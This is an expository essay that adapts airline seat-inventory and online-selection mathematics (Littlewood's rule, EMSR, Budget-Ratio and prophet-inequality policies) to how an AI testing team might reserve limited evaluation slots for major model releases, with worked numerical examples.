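If a major release is worth 20 instead of 4, the team should protect five slots instead of three. The reserve grows by only two slots, even though the stakes are five times as high, because a slot has no value to a major release that never comes. The chance of needing each further slot falls quickly, from 32% for the third to 14% for the fourth and 5% for the fifth, so the value of a major release has to rise by a larger factor each time to justify one more.

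The number of major releases the team expects can affect the reserve more than the value of each one. If a major release is again worth 4, the team should protect two slots when it expects one such release on average, and five when it expects four. Doubling the expected number from two to four increases the reserve as much as making each major release five times as valuable.

The total number of slots doesn't affect the protection level, except that a team can't protect more slots than it has. With twelve slots and the same forecast, the team should still protect three and open the other nine to routine releases. A rule such as "keep half of all slots for major releases" would protect three slots out of six but six out of twelve. Van Ryzin and Talluri describe a similar mistake at American Airlines. When it first offered discount fares, the airline set aside a fixed portion of the seats on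 every flight, then found that demand differed too much between flights for this to work well.

The number of routine releases doesn't affect the protection level either, but it determines whether the reserve makes any difference. If three or fewer arrive, a greedy team can test them all and still have the three slots it should have protected, so it has no need to turn any away and loses nothing. If four arrive, it loses about 0.3 on average compared with a team that follows the rule. The loss rises to 1.7 with five and 4.1 with six.

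Light tests can also raise the protection level. In the earlier example, where a deep test added 0.2 for a routine release and 3 for a major one, they would raise it from three to four.

Gallego and Topaloglu describe two further adjustments. An airline that turns away a full-fare passenger may lose that customer for good, so it can add a penalty to the value of a full fare. If an evaluator thought that missing a major release would lose it trust worth an extra 4, it would value each one at 8 and protect four slots. The second adjustment applies when unused capacity still has some value. An embedded team can examine a developer's monitoring if no major model arrives. If that work is worth 0.6 per slot, the team should subtract 0.6 from the value of both kinds of test. The ratio becomes 0.4 to 3.4, and the team should again protect four slots.

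Uncertainty about the number of major releases can raise or lower the number of slots worth protecting. When demand follows a bell curve, the protection level is the average demand plus a multiple of the standard deviation, which measures how widely demand varies. As van Ryzin and Talluri show, the multiple is positive if a major release is worth more than twice as much as a routine one, negative if it is worth less than twice as much, and zero if it is worth exactly twice as much. A less certain forecast is therefore a reason to protect more slots in the first case and fewer in the second. The multiple rises slowly, from 0.67 when a major release is worth 4 times as much as a routine one to 1.64 at 20 times and 2.33 at 100 times.

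Large airlines have long booking records, but a testing team may have seen only a handful of major releases. *Hierarchical Empirical-Bayes Forecasting of Sparse Counts with Exposure* (Gudavadze, 2026) applies a similar protection rule to premium cabins on quiet routes, where most periods bring no bookings. With so little history, the average rate is uncertain, so the forecast should allow for a wider range of outcomes than a Poisson distribution with a single estimated rate. Suppose the testing team bases its forecast on about two past releases. The average stays at two, but the variance (the square of the standard deviation) doubles from 2 to 4. If a major release is worth 4, the protection level is still three. If it is worth 20, the level rises from five to six, because the wider forecast assigns more probability to years with unusually many major releases.

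### More than two kinds of release

Some real models fall between routine and major releases, so suppose there is also a middle class of substantial upgrades, each worth 2. The routine releases come first, then the upgrades, then the major releases. On average, there are two upgrades and two major releases.

When an upgrade arrives, the team need only consider major releases, so Littlewood's rule still works. The ratio of the values is one half, and the team should protect two slots. When a routine release arrives, the team must consider both more valuable classes, which is harder. Peter Belobaba, who described a computer system for setting such limits in *Application of a Probabilistic Decision Model to Airline Seat Inventory Control* (1989), devised two shortcuts called EMSR ("expected marginal seat revenue").

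EMSR-a applies Littlewood's rule to each of the more valuable classes separately and adds up the results. Before giving a slot to a routine release, the team would protect three slots for major releases and two for upgrades, for a total of five. EMSR-b combines the more valuable classes into one. The team expects four major releases and upgrades in total, with an average value of 3, so it protects each additional slot as long as the chance of needing it is above one third. This also gives five, which is the exact answer here.

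The reserves are nested, so a more important model can use any slot open to a less important one. Of six slots, routine releases can take at most one, routine releases and upgrades together can take at most four, and major releases can take any that are left. If the team instead divided the slots into separate blocks, it might have to turn away a major release while a slot for routine releases stood empty.

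EMSR-a can protect too many slots when it treats similar models as separate classes. Suppose the team expects one major release from each of two companies and puts each company in its own class. Under EMSR-a, the team would protect two slots for each company, four in total. But a slot that one company doesn't need can go to the other, so the right number is three, as in the original example. EMSR-b gives three because it pools the two companies before applying the rule. Protecting the extra slot under EMSR-a would reduce the value the team gets by about 0.4 on average.

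Van Ryzin and Talluri report that in Belobaba's airline studies, EMSR-b consistently came within 0.5% of the best possible revenue, while EMSR-a sometimes fell short by nearly 1.5%. A later study using Lufthansa's data found neither method clearly better. McGill and van Ryzin cite a proof that the EMSR method can do arbitrarily badly under some patterns of demand. Airlines adopted these shortcuts before anyone had published an exact solution for several fare classes, and then grew used to them. A testing team with a dozen slots has less reason to use them, since an ordinary computer can find the exact answer almost at once.

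### Releases in any order

AI developers don't release all their routine models before their major ones. When the order is mixed, the team can no longer rely on a single protection level for the whole year, but it can still compare the value of a test now with the value of keeping the slot. To do so it calculates

F(t, b) = E[max{v(t) + F(t+1, b−1), F(t+1, b)}].

Here t is the current step, for example a month, and b is the number of slots left. As in the allocation model, v(t) is the value of testing the model that arrives at step t, or 0 if none arrives. F(t, b) is the total value the team can expect from step t until the end of the period if it makes the best decision each time. E is the average over everything that might arrive at step t.

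The two terms inside the brackets are the team's two choices. If it tests the model, it gains v(t) and enters the next step with one fewer slot. If it declines, it gains nothing now and keeps all b slots. "Max" means the team takes the better of the two. F is zero when no slots are left or after the last step. The team can therefore start at the end of the period and work backwards, using the answer for each step to calculate the one before.

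It follows that the team should test a model if

v(t) ≥ F(t+1, b) − F(t+1, b−1).

The right-hand side is the general form of the opportunity cost, which is the drop in expected future value from losing one slot. The same test works for any release, routine or major. If a model needs two slots, the team replaces b−1 with b−2. Lee and Hersh published a method of this kind for airlines in *A Model for Dynamic Airline Seat Inventory Control with Multiple Seat Bookings* (1993). The method requires no assumption about the order of bookings, and its results reduce to a set of critical values that an airline can look up when a request arrives.

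Suppose each month has a 10% chance of a major release, which is worth 4 to test, a 50% chance of a routine release, which is worth 1, and a 40% chance of no release. A routine release has arrived today and the team has one slot left. If there is only one more month, keeping the slot is worth 0.1 × 4 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.9. Testing today's model is worth 1, so the team should test it.

If two months remain after this one, the team has an extra chance to use the slot. Next month, it would have a 10% chance of earning 4 and a 50% chance of earning 1. Otherwise, it would keep the slot, which would then be worth 0.9. The average value of waiting is 0.4 + 0.5 + 0.36, or 1.26, so the team should turn today's model away. Repeating the calculation gives the following table.

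| Months still to come | Opportunity cost with one slot left | Opportunity cost with two slots left | Slots to protect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.26 | 0.54 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.53 | 0.84 | 1 |
| 4 | 1.78 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 5 | 2.00 | 1.07 | 2 |

The value of holding back a slot falls as the end of the period approaches, because fewer chances remain to use it. It is also lower when the team has more slots. A model that the team should refuse in January may therefore deserve a test in May, even if the model has not changed.

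Littlewood's rule would give a smaller reserve of one slot in this case, because over five months there is a 41% chance of at least one major release and an 8% chance of two or more. The rule assumes that all the routine releases have already come, so it leaves out the chance that a slot kept today could go to a routine release later. But McGill and van Ryzin report a 1976 simulation in which an airline that applied the rule more than once before departure did as well as one that used a more complex method without this assumption. A testing team could update its reserve every month in the same way, although a mistake of one slot matters more to a team with six slots than to an airline with hundreds of seats.

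A team also has to decide whether to change its reserve after a major release arrives early and takes a slot. As van Ryzin and Talluri explain, airlines usually reduce the reserve by one after each full-fare booking, because they expect a certain total number of full-fare passengers. That makes sense for a testing team that knows exactly two major models are due this year. But if major releases arrive independently at a steady rate, an early one doesn't make later ones any less likely. The team should then reduce its reserve only as time passes, and if releases tend to cluster, it might have reason to increase it.

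### What a team needs to know

Belobaba writes that controlling seats effectively depends on forecasts of future bookings, the value of each fare type and the ability to make systematic trade-offs between requests. A testing team needs the following information for the calculations above.

| Information | Littlewood's rule | Releases in any order |
|---|---|---|
| Number of slots, and the period they have to cover | Needed | Needed |
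| Value of a deep test for each class of model | Only the ratio | Only the ratios |
| Class of each model when it arrives | Needed | Needed |
| Future major releases | Probability of each possible number | Probability of one at each step |
| Future routine releases | Not needed | Probability of one at each step |

An average number of major releases is not enough by itself, because the protection level depends on the chance of two, three or more. (A team with no forecast at all can still cap the number of routine tests, but it needs a different kind of rule to set the cap.)

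The basic versions of these methods also assume that the number of routine releases doesn't help predict the number of major ones, and that refusing one model doesn't change which models come later. The second assumption is often false for airlines, since a traveller who can't get a cheap ticket may buy an expensive one. Van Ryzin and Talluri show how to adjust Littlewood's rule for this, but they note that airlines often have to make up the probability that a customer will pay more. An evaluator would need a similar estimate of how likely a developer is to withhold its next major model after a refusal.

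Finally, all these calculations maximize the average result. That suits an airline, which makes millions of booking decisions a year, so good and bad luck largely cancel out. A testing team with six slots may decide whether to hold one back only a few times a year, so it could reasonably accept a slightly lower average to reduce the chance of having no slot left for a major release.

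## How much does a greedy scheduler lose when the release pattern is known?

A team can find its best policy by working backwards from the end of the year, but this doesn't show how much worse that policy does than perfect foresight. A simple rule sometimes does as well as foresight, but usually some loss is unavoidable because the team doesn't know which models are actually coming.

Mathematicians study this loss through the hiring problem described earlier, which they call the multi-secretary problem. It has n candidates (here, releases) for k places (slots), and each candidate's value is an independent draw from a known distribution. The team therefore knows how many releases will come and how likely each value is, but not which release will have which value. (In the better-known secretary problem, the manager tries to maximize the chance of hiring the single best candidate, not the total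 ability of those hired.)

### One slot and two releases

Suppose a team has one testing slot and expects two releases. Each release has a 50% chance of being routine (worth 1), a 30% chance of being major (worth 4), and a 20% chance of being exceptional (worth 10). A greedy team tests the first release and gets an average value of 3.7.

The best policy is to test the first release if it is worth 4 or 10, since both exceed the second release's average value of 3.7, and otherwise wait. This earns 0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.5 × 3.7 = 5.05 on average. Someone who knew both values would pick the larger one, which is 10 with probability 0.36, 4 with probability 0.39 and 1 with probability 0.25, for an average of 5.41.

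The remaining gap of 0.36 comes entirely from one sequence, a major release followed by an exceptional one. This happens 6% of the time and the team loses 6 when it does, so the average loss is 0.06 × 6 = 0.36. The team still chose correctly, since a certain 4 is better than an average of 3.7.

Vera and Banerjee (2019), in *The Bayesian Prophet*, turn this kind of accounting into a general method. They make the prophet copy each of the team's decisions and compensate it for any resulting drop in the best total it can still reach. The compensation adds up to exactly the team's regret, so they can limit the regret by limiting how often compensation is needed and how large it is each time.

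### Twenty releases and five slots

Now suppose that 20 releases are coming, the team has five slots, and each release has a one-in-four chance of being major and is otherwise routine. A greedy team tests the first five and earns 5 × 1.75 = 8.75 on average. The hindsight optimum is 5 for filling the slots, plus 3 for each major release tested. It tests 4.24 major releases on average, for a total of about 17.7, so the greedy team earns just under half the optimum.

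The team can get the full 17.7 with a simple rule. It tests every major release while it has slots, and skips routine ones until the number of releases left, including the current one, equals the number of slots left. From then on it tests every release.

This method gives the best possible result. Every slot gets used, because the team stops refusing releases once there are only just enough left to fill the remaining slots. If the team never tests a routine release, all five slots go to major ones. If it does test a routine release, it still has a slot free at that point, so it has not yet turned away a major release, and it turns nothing away from then on. It therefore tests every major release of the year and fills the other slots with routine ones.

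The proof doesn't use the one-in-four chance. The rule does as well as a choice made with hindsight on every sequence, however rare major releases are and whatever order they come in. The team only has to know how many releases are coming and recognize a major one when it arrives. If the number of releases is uncertain, the result no longer holds, because a month without a release adds a third possible value, 0.

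The rule gives routine releases an average of only 0.76 slots out of five, and in 59% of years it gives them none. Any routine releases that do get tested are among the last releases of the year.

How much a greedy team loses depends on how scarce the slots are. With 15 slots for the same 20 releases, it would earn 26.25 out of about 30. If the ratio of slots to releases stays the same, the loss grows with the number of releases. A greedy team would lose about 105 with 200 releases and 50 slots, compared with 9 with 20 releases and 5 slots.

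### The Budget-Ratio policy

With three values, no rule can match hindsight every time, as the example with two releases shows. But *Uniformly Bounded Regret in the Multi-Secretary Problem* (Arlotto and Gurvich, 2017) proves that if abilities take a fixed, finite set of values with known probabilities, some policy keeps the average loss, or regret, below a fixed amount, however large n and k become.

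Their Budget-Ratio policy uses a single number, the slots left divided by the releases left. Suppose again that 20% of releases are exceptional, 30% are major and 50% are routine. If the ratio is between 0.2 and 0.5, the team can expect to have room for every exceptional release and some of the major ones. The policy allows testing of major releases only when there is room for at least half of them, which requires a ratio of at least 0.35. The same rule for routine releases requires a ratio of at least 0.75.

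| Slots left ÷ releases left | What the team tests |
|---|---|
| Below 0.35 | Exceptional releases only |
| 0.35 to 0.75 | Exceptional and major releases |
| 0.75 or more | Everything |

A team with five slots for 20 releases starts with a ratio of 0.25 slots per remaining release, so it tests only exceptional releases. If it has used two slots after 12 releases, it has three left for the remaining eight, a ratio of 0.375, and should test a major release. If it has used three, the ratio is 0.25 and it should not test the same release.

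The regret stays bounded because the policy corrects itself. At a ratio of 0.30, the team tests only exceptional releases and uses 0.2 slots per release on average, which is less than the 0.30 available, so the ratio tends to rise. At 0.40, it also tests major releases and uses 0.5 slots per release, so the ratio tends to fall. The ratio therefore moves towards 0.35 from either side and stays close to it until near the end.

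While the ratio is close to 0.35, the team tests every exceptional release, refuses every routine one and uses the rest of its slots on major releases. The prophet does nearly the same. They choose different major releases, but this matters little because all major releases have the same value. The team can lose a significant amount only after the ratio has moved far from 0.35.

When many releases are left, only a long run of unusual luck can move the ratio that far, and the chance of this shrinks exponentially with the number of releases left. If the chance were a half with one release left, a quarter with two, an eighth with three and so on, the total would never exceed one, however many releases there were. The real probabilities differ, but their sum is also finite. Adding more releases at the start of the year therefore adds almost nothing to the regret.

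The Budget-Ratio policy is slightly suboptimal. With one slot and two releases left, the best rule is to test the first if it is worth more than the average release, but the policy uses roughly the median instead. Such errors lose little because they occur mainly near the end, when few releases remain. In Arlotto and Gurvich's calculations with 1,000 and 10,000 candidates, the policy performed very close to the optimum.

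### Why fixed schedules fall behind

A team could instead set its rules in January and keep to them. Such a schedule may treat March and November differently, but it can't respond to how many slots the team has used. Arlotto and Gurvich prove that even the best fixed schedule generally has regret that grows with the square root of n.

In their illustration, candidates have one of three equally common values, and there are half as many places as candidates. The natural fixed plan accepts all of the top candidates, half of the middle ones and none of the rest. With 10,000 candidates and 5,000 places, this plan fills an average of about 4,950 places by the time 100 candidates are left. The standard deviation is about 50, so the chance that no places remain is roughly one in six. In that case, the manager misses about 33 top candidates after accepting more than 1,600 middle ones. A manager who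 tracked the remaining places would have stopped accepting middle candidates in time.

With 100 candidates, the same plan would run out about ten candidates early with similar probability. Its loss therefore grows about tenfold when the problem is 100 times as large, while the Budget-Ratio policy's loss stays bounded.

However, if there are clearly fewer slots than top-value releases, a fixed rule of testing only those releases also has bounded regret. An evaluator that can't keep up even with the most important models therefore has little to gain from revising its rule.

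### When one kind of release is rare

The limit on the Budget-Ratio policy's regret is the same for every n and k, but it depends on how common each value is. Arlotto and Gurvich credit the computer scientist Robert Kleinberg with an example that shows why. The values are 1, 2 and 3. The probability is slightly more than half for the bottom value, a small 2ε for the middle value and slightly less than half for the top value.

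If ε is 0.01, then 10,000 candidates include on average 4,600 worth 3, 200 worth 2 and 5,200 worth 1. The regret is largest with 4,700 places, when the manager expects to have room for about 100 of the 200 candidates worth 2. But the number of candidates worth 3 has a standard deviation of about 50, so in hindsight the right choice could be to take nearly all of those worth 2 or almost none. The manager has to accept or refuse many of them before finding out which choice is right.

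Even under the best policy, the largest regret over all n and k grows at least in proportion to 1/ε as ε shrinks, so making the middle value half as common roughly doubles it. A rough calculation explains the 1/ε. With s candidates left, the number of top ones varies by about √s, while the number of middle ones is about 2εs. When s is below about 1/ε², there are too few middle candidates to absorb the variation. Over those last 1/ε² or so candidates, the manager's errors can add up to about √(1/ε²), or 1/ε.

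For safety testing, this means the simple rule does as well as hindsight when releases have only two levels of importance, however rare the major ones are. The hard case is an uncommon release of middling importance, which deserves a slot only if few more important models follow.

### Planning again after each decision

The Budget-Ratio policy belongs to a family of methods that airlines and mathematicians call re-solving. The team plans as though future releases will match their averages exactly, acts once, and then plans again with the slots it has left. *Degeneracy is OK* (Jiang, Ma and Zhang, 2022) traces how the guarantees improved. In 1998, Talluri and van Ryzin showed that planning only once gives regret of order √n. In 2008, Reiman and Wang showed that regret grows more slowly than this if the policy plans again just once. In 2012, Jasin and Kumar obtained bounded regret by planning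 again at every step, though only under technical conditions that later authors removed.

A team that keeps replanning can still do badly if it follows each new plan too literally. Arlotto and Gurvich examine a policy that accepts borderline candidates at exactly the rate in the latest plan. Suppose a team has half as many slots as releases, just enough on average to test every exceptional and major one. If it falls slightly behind, it refuses some major releases under the new plan. If it gets slightly ahead, it tests some routine ones. The team alternates between these errors, and its regret grows with n. The Budget-Ratio policy avoids this because it changes its rule only when the ratio of remaining slots to remaining releases crosses 0.35 or 0.75, well away from 0.5.

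Vera and Banerjee's own policy, the Bayes Selector, estimates how likely the team is to regret each action in hindsight and picks the one the team is less likely to regret. In the policy's simplest form, the team tests a kind of release if an average future would leave enough tests for at least half of the releases of that kind still to come. With the three values above, this gives the same thresholds of 0.35 for major releases and 0.75 for routine ones.

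The Bayes Selector also has bounded regret in more complicated settings, such as when releases arrive at random times or the value of one release affects the odds for the next. The team can estimate the probabilities by simulation, and errors in the estimates add to the regret rather than multiply it. RAMS, a policy from Besbes and colleagues, also uses simulation. The team generates many possible futures, calculates the best total in each with and without testing the current model, and chooses the action with the higher average.

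### Values on a scale, and tests of different sizes

Real models can have values other than these three. If values can fall anywhere in a range, two releases are almost never interchangeable, so the team loses a little whenever it picks the slightly worse one. Regret then usually grows with n. For values spread evenly over one range, the best possible growth rate is log n.

Gaps between values make this worse. Suppose routine releases are worth between 0.5 and 1.5 and major ones between 3 and 5, with nothing in between. If there are about as many slots as major releases, a small change in luck determines whether the last slot should go to the best routine release or the worst major one. Zhang's *Tight Lower Bounds for the Multi-Secretary Problem via Bellman Certificates* (2026) proves that for two evenly spread groups like these, even the best policy's regret grows as (log n)². Besbes and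 colleagues show that it can grow almost as fast as √n if very few values lie near the edges of the gap. Their remedy is to move the threshold into the gap whenever it comes close to an edge. A team that calculated a threshold of 1.4 would therefore refuse all routine releases, including those worth between 1.4 and 1.5.

Tests also differ in size, meaning the amount of capacity they need. If every release has the same value, the team should run the small tests. *Logarithmic regret in the dynamic and stochastic knapsack problem with equal rewards* (2018) proves that testing only releases under a size limit, recalculated as capacity runs down, keeps regret within order log n. When both value and size vary, Zhang's *Online Resource Allocation with Continuous Random Consumption* (2026) finds that regret depends on how many requests have a value per unit of capacity close to the threshold.

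When releases need different numbers of slots, a wrong acceptance can lose more value than a wrong refusal. Suppose a team has three slots left and a complicated release, worth 5, would take all of them. If the team refuses it and nothing else arrives, it loses 5. If the team accepts it and three major releases worth 12 in total follow, it loses 7. Similarly, in Vera and Banerjee's accounting, a wrong refusal loses at most the highest value of any request, while a wrong acceptance can lose up to that much for every unit of capacity it uses.

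*Bayesian Online Multiple Testing* (Ao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies a related problem in which a researcher has a limited allowance for false discoveries, and some results add to the allowance. Standard re-solving policies accept too much in this setting because they count on additions that may not come in time. Keeping a small buffer greatly reduces the loss.

### Five to twenty releases a year

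A large developer might release between five and 20 models a year, far fewer than the thousands in the mathematicians' examples, so the formulas for large n can mislead. With 20 releases, (log n)², the better rate in the long run, is about 9, while √n is only about 4.5. (log n)² becomes the smaller of the two only at around 5,500 releases.

Bounded regret can also be a weak guarantee. Vera and Banerjee's limit is the highest value multiplied by the sum of 2/p over all the other values, where p is the probability of each. With five slots, 20 releases and two values, the limit is 4 × 2/0.75, or 10.7, which is more than the 9 a greedy team loses. With values of 1, 4 and 10, the limit is 107, although the hindsight optimum for the whole year is 42. The hindsight optimum would reach ten times the limit after roughly 500 releases, or 25 years at 20 a year.

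A small team doesn't need these limits, because it can calculate the results exactly. With 20 releases and five slots, there are only 100 combinations of remaining slots and remaining releases to work through. The table uses the values 1, 4 and 10 with the same probabilities as before.

| Policy | 5 releases, 2 slots | 20 releases, 5 slots |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 7.40 | 18.50 |
| Good fixed schedule | 11.73 | 39.40 |
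| Budget-Ratio | 12.08 | 40.55 |
| Best possible without foresight | 12.11 | 40.62 |
| Hindsight optimum | 12.95 | 42.01 |

With 20 releases, the fixed schedule tests only exceptional models in the first 14, also accepts major ones in the next five, and accepts any model in the last. It earns more than twice as much as the greedy policy, so most of the gain comes from being selective at all. Revising the rule after each decision adds only about 3%. The Budget-Ratio policy is nearly optimal even with five releases, although the theorem behind it guarantees almost nothing for so short a year.

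Revising helps more when the forecast is wrong. Suppose a team plans for 20% of releases to be exceptional, but only 10% are, and the other 10% are routine. The fixed schedule keeps too many slots closed for too long and earns 26.4 on average. The Budget-Ratio policy, with the same mistaken thresholds, earns 29.5, out of a hindsight optimum of 31.7. When fewer exceptional models arrive than expected, unused slots raise the ratio, so the team starts testing major releases sooner, even if it hasn't noticed that its forecast was wrong.

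A team could also try to learn the probabilities during the year. Lyu (2026), in *Resource-Adaptive Stochastic Gradient Descent for Online Linear Programming without Re-solving*, assigns a value to each unit of capacity and adjusts it after every request, raising it when capacity is being used too fast and lowering it when there is some to spare. This keeps the regret to order log n without any initial forecast, provided that the requests meet certain regularity conditions. But the method is built for systems that handle huge numbers of requests, and the size of its adjustments doesn't begin to vary until there are more than 128 requests. A testing team's year would end long before it received that many, so it would have to rely mainly on its initial forecast.

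## What can be guaranteed when future releases cannot be forecast?

The policies so far rely on a forecast of how many major releases will come. A testing team that has no forecast, or doesn't trust the one it has, can look for a policy with a high competitive ratio, which is the share of the hindsight optimum that the team is guaranteed to get whatever happens. In the opening example with one slot, this share was one quarter for the greedy policy and zero for reservation. A team with several slots can guarantee a larger share than either policy does by using some slots greedily and reserving the rest.

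### A cap on routine tests

*Toward Robust Revenue Management* (Ball and Queyranne, 2009) studies an airline that knows its fares but has no forecast of demand. Its solution for two fares also applies to two kinds of release, routine and major. Let r be the value of a routine release divided by the value of a major one. In the worked examples, r is one quarter. The team lets routine releases use at most a share s of its slots, while major releases can use any slot.

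Suppose enough routine releases arrive to fill every slot, and no major ones follow. The team fills a share s of its slots. With hindsight it would have filled them all, so it gets a share s of the optimum.

Now suppose the same routine releases arrive, followed by enough major ones to fill every slot. If a major release counts as 1, the team earns s × r + (1 − s) per slot and the hindsight optimum is 1. The team's share of the optimum is therefore 1 − s(1 − r).

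A higher cap helps in the quiet year and hurts in the busy one. The guarantee is highest when the two shares are equal:

s = 1 − s(1 − r), which gives s = 1/(2 − r).

The cap and the guarantee are equal. When r is one quarter, both are 4/7, or about 57%, so a team with seven slots should test at most four routine releases. The table assumes that at least seven routine releases come first.

| Major releases that follow | Capped team | Greedy team | Hindsight optimum | Capped team's share | Greedy team's share |
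|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 7 | 7 | 57% | 100% |
| 1 | 8 | 7 | 10 | 80% | 70% |
| 3 | 16 | 7 | 16 | 100% | 44% |
| 5 | 16 | 7 | 22 | 73% | 32% |
| 7 | 16 | 7 | 28 | 57% | 25% |

No policy can guarantee more than 4/7. The quiet year and the busy year look the same while the routine releases are arriving, so the team has to decide how many of those releases to test before it knows which year it is in. If it tests more than four, it gets less than 4/7 in the busy year, and if it tests fewer than four, it gets less than 4/7 in the quiet year.

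When 4/7 of the slots is not a whole number, the team can reach the guarantee only by randomizing. With a single slot, it could test a routine release with probability 4/7, and would then average 4/7 of the optimum in both the quiet and the busy year. But a manager might find it hard to defend a random decision, and in any one year the result would be no better than under pure greed or pure reservation.

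Unlike the protection level in Littlewood's rule, the cap is a share of the slots, so a team with twelve slots would protect about five. If major releases came at an average of two a year, as in the earlier example, that team would earn 14.9 on average, about 8% less than the 16.1 it could have earned by protecting three. The greedy policy would earn 12.

The method also works for more than two kinds of release. *On Policies for Single-leg Revenue Management with Limited Demand Information* (Ma, Simchi-Levi and Teo, 2018) restates the general formula. Each value is assigned a number, which is 1 minus the ratio of the next lower value to that value, with 0 counted as the value below the lowest. The guarantee is 1 divided by the sum of these numbers. If routine releases, upgrades and major releases have values of 1, 2 and 4, the sum is 1 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 2, so the team can guarantee half the optimum.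 Routine releases can use up to half of the slots, routine releases and upgrades together can use up to three quarters, and only major releases can use the last quarter.

Every additional kind of release lowers the guarantee. With three kinds, worth 1, 4 and 10, it is 43%. Ball and Queyranne proved that the guarantee has no fixed minimum above zero if the number of kinds is unlimited, according to *Online Resource Allocation with Customer Choice* (2015). But it can approach zero only if the range of values also grows without limit. If all values lie between 1 and 4, the guarantee never falls below 1/(1 + ln 4), or 42%, however many kinds there are.

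### Using a forecast without depending on it

A team that can't predict the number of major releases may still be able to put a minimum or maximum on it. *Revenue Management with Limited Demand Information* derives the best fixed caps for an airline that knows only the minimum and maximum demand for each fare. If the team with seven slots is sure that at most three major releases will come, it can cap routine tests at five and guarantee 71% of the optimum instead of 57%. If it also knows that at least one will come, the same cap guarantees 81%.

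These guarantees fail if the limits are wrong. *Single-Leg Revenue Management with Advice* proposes a safer way to use a forecast. The team first chooses the lowest share it will accept in any future, then follows the forecast as far as that minimum allows. If the team with seven slots insists on at least 40%, it can set its cap anywhere from three to five routine tests. If the forecast is for no major releases, the team should choose five, which gets it 71% if the forecast is right and at least 46% if it is wrong. If the forecast is for seven major releases, the team should choose three, which gets it 68% if the forecast is right and at least 43% if it is wrong.

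The paper's best policies can also switch between sets of caps during the year, although fixed caps did just as well for most forecasts in its simulations. Both methods outperformed Ball and Queyranne's policy even when the forecasts were very inaccurate.

### The prophet inequality

Sometimes a team knows the odds for each release on a list but not the actual values. It might think that one developer's next model has a 50% chance of being major and another's only 10%. If the team has one slot and the values are independent of one another, the prophet inequality guarantees that some policy achieves at least half the hindsight optimum on average. Ulrich Krengel and Louis Sucheston proved this in the 1970s. In 1984 Ester Samuel-Cahn showed that the team can get the same guarantee by setting one fixed threshold and testing the first release whose value exceeds it.

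*Threshold Rules for the Classical Prophet Inequality* (Zhang, 2026) gives a short proof. With one slot, the hindsight optimum H is the value of the most important release. The team sets its threshold at half the average of H, or E[H]/2. The chance that at least one release exceeds the threshold is p. The proof splits the value of the tested release into the threshold and the excess above it.

The team uses its slot with probability p, so the threshold part is worth p × E[H]/2 on average. With probability 1 − p, no release all year exceeds the threshold, so the slot is still free with at least that probability when any given release arrives. Because the values are independent, the team collects on average at least a share 1 − p of the total excess of all the releases. That total averages at least E[H] − E[H]/2, which is E[H]/2. Adding the two parts gives at least

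p × E[H]/2 + (1 − p) × E[H]/2 = E[H]/2.

In the opening example at even odds, the hindsight optimum averages 2.5, so the threshold is 1.25 and the team refuses the update. If the chance of a major release is one in ten, the threshold falls to 0.65 and the team tests the update. In both cases this is the better choice. The rule guarantees half the optimum but isn't always the best policy. At a chance of 30%, for example, the threshold is 0.95, so the team tests the update for a value of 1, although waiting would average 1.2.

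No rule can guarantee more than half the average value that a prophet, who knows future releases in advance, would get. Suppose that today's update is worth 1 and a later release has a 1% chance of being worth 100 and is otherwise worth nothing. The team gets an average value of 1 whether it tests the update or waits, while the prophet averages 1.99. A rare but extremely important release is therefore the hardest case.

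The team doesn't need to know the order of the releases, because the proof doesn't depend on it. The team may not need to know the odds either. Zhang shows that it can use a random threshold, such as the highest value from a comparable past year, and still average half the optimum. This works only if the past year is a fair draw from the same odds as the coming one.

The guarantee rises to about 74.5% if every release has the same odds and the team knows how many are coming (Giambartolomei, Mallmann-Trenn and Saona, 2024, *IID Prophet Inequality with Random Horizon*). But it can fall to as little as 1/n for n releases if their values rise and fall together, as *Threshold Dynamics and Correlated Prophet Inequalities* (Correa, Fichtl and colleagues, 2026) proves.

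More slots also help, because good and bad luck are more likely to cancel out. Besbes and colleagues cite a proof by Saeed Alaei that a team with k slots can guarantee 1 − 1/√(k + 3) of the optimum, a result that others have since improved. This is 50% with one slot, 67% with six, 75% with 13 and 90% with 97. (If the releases all share one known distribution with only a few values, the bounded-regret policies described earlier do better still over a long period.)

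Ball and Queyranne's guarantee doesn't improve in this way and would still be 57% with 700 slots. Ma and colleagues explain the difference. In the prophet inequality, every release on the team's list is certain to appear, even if its value is uncertain. In Ball and Queyranne's model, the team knows the possible values but doesn't know whether any major release will come.

### When nobody knows how many releases are coming

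Slots reserved for a model that never comes are wasted. Suppose a team with five slots expects 20 releases and follows the earlier rule of skipping routine ones until near the end, but the year ends after 12 releases. If each release has a one-in-four chance of being major, the team averages 11.7 out of a possible 13.8 and leaves about two slots unused. If the year ends after only five releases, it averages 5, while a greedy team would have averaged 8.75.

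Even knowing the odds for the number of releases may not be enough to guarantee a good result. Giambartolomei and colleagues study a team that has one slot and knows how likely each number of releases is, but not which release will be the last. In general, no policy can guarantee this team any fixed share of the hindsight optimum. The guarantee of about one half returns if the chance that the current release is the last never falls during the year. For this case, *Predict and Match* (2020) proves that a fixed threshold secures 1/(2 − 1/μ) of the optimum, where μ is the average number of releases. The team sets the threshold so that one release in μ would exceed it. If it expects five releases, it accepts the first one in the top fifth of possible values and secures 56%.

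The problem is harder when a series is likely to continue for longer the longer it has already lasted. Giambartolomei and colleagues mention television shows, which are most at risk of cancellation in their early seasons. An evaluator's access to a developer might follow a similar pattern if new agreements often collapse but established ones tend to last. The evaluator would then have good reason to use its slots early in the first year and be more selective later.

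*Online Resource Allocation under Horizon Uncertainty* (Balseiro, Kroer and Kumar, 2022) shows that a team dividing a large budget among requests can't guarantee any fixed share of the optimum unless it knows a maximum number of requests. Suppose a team has 100 days of expert time for testing models, and the value of a test grows with the square root of the days spent on it, so each extra day on a model adds less than the day before. The team should spend ten days on each model if ten come, and one day on each if 100 come. If it plans for ten models and receives 100, or plans for 100 and receives ten, it gets only 32% of the optimum.

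With this square-root pattern, the team could do better by planning for a number between ten and 100, but Balseiro and colleagues show that for any number it picks, some pattern of diminishing returns would limit it to no more than 32%. Their method instead uses the budget faster at the beginning, in case few requests arrive, and gradually slows down. For 10 to 100 requests, the best such schedule secures 54% when budgets are large. The guarantee falls slowly as the range gets wider, and a simple version of the schedule secures at least 1/(1 + ln(b/a)) if the number of requests lies between a and b.

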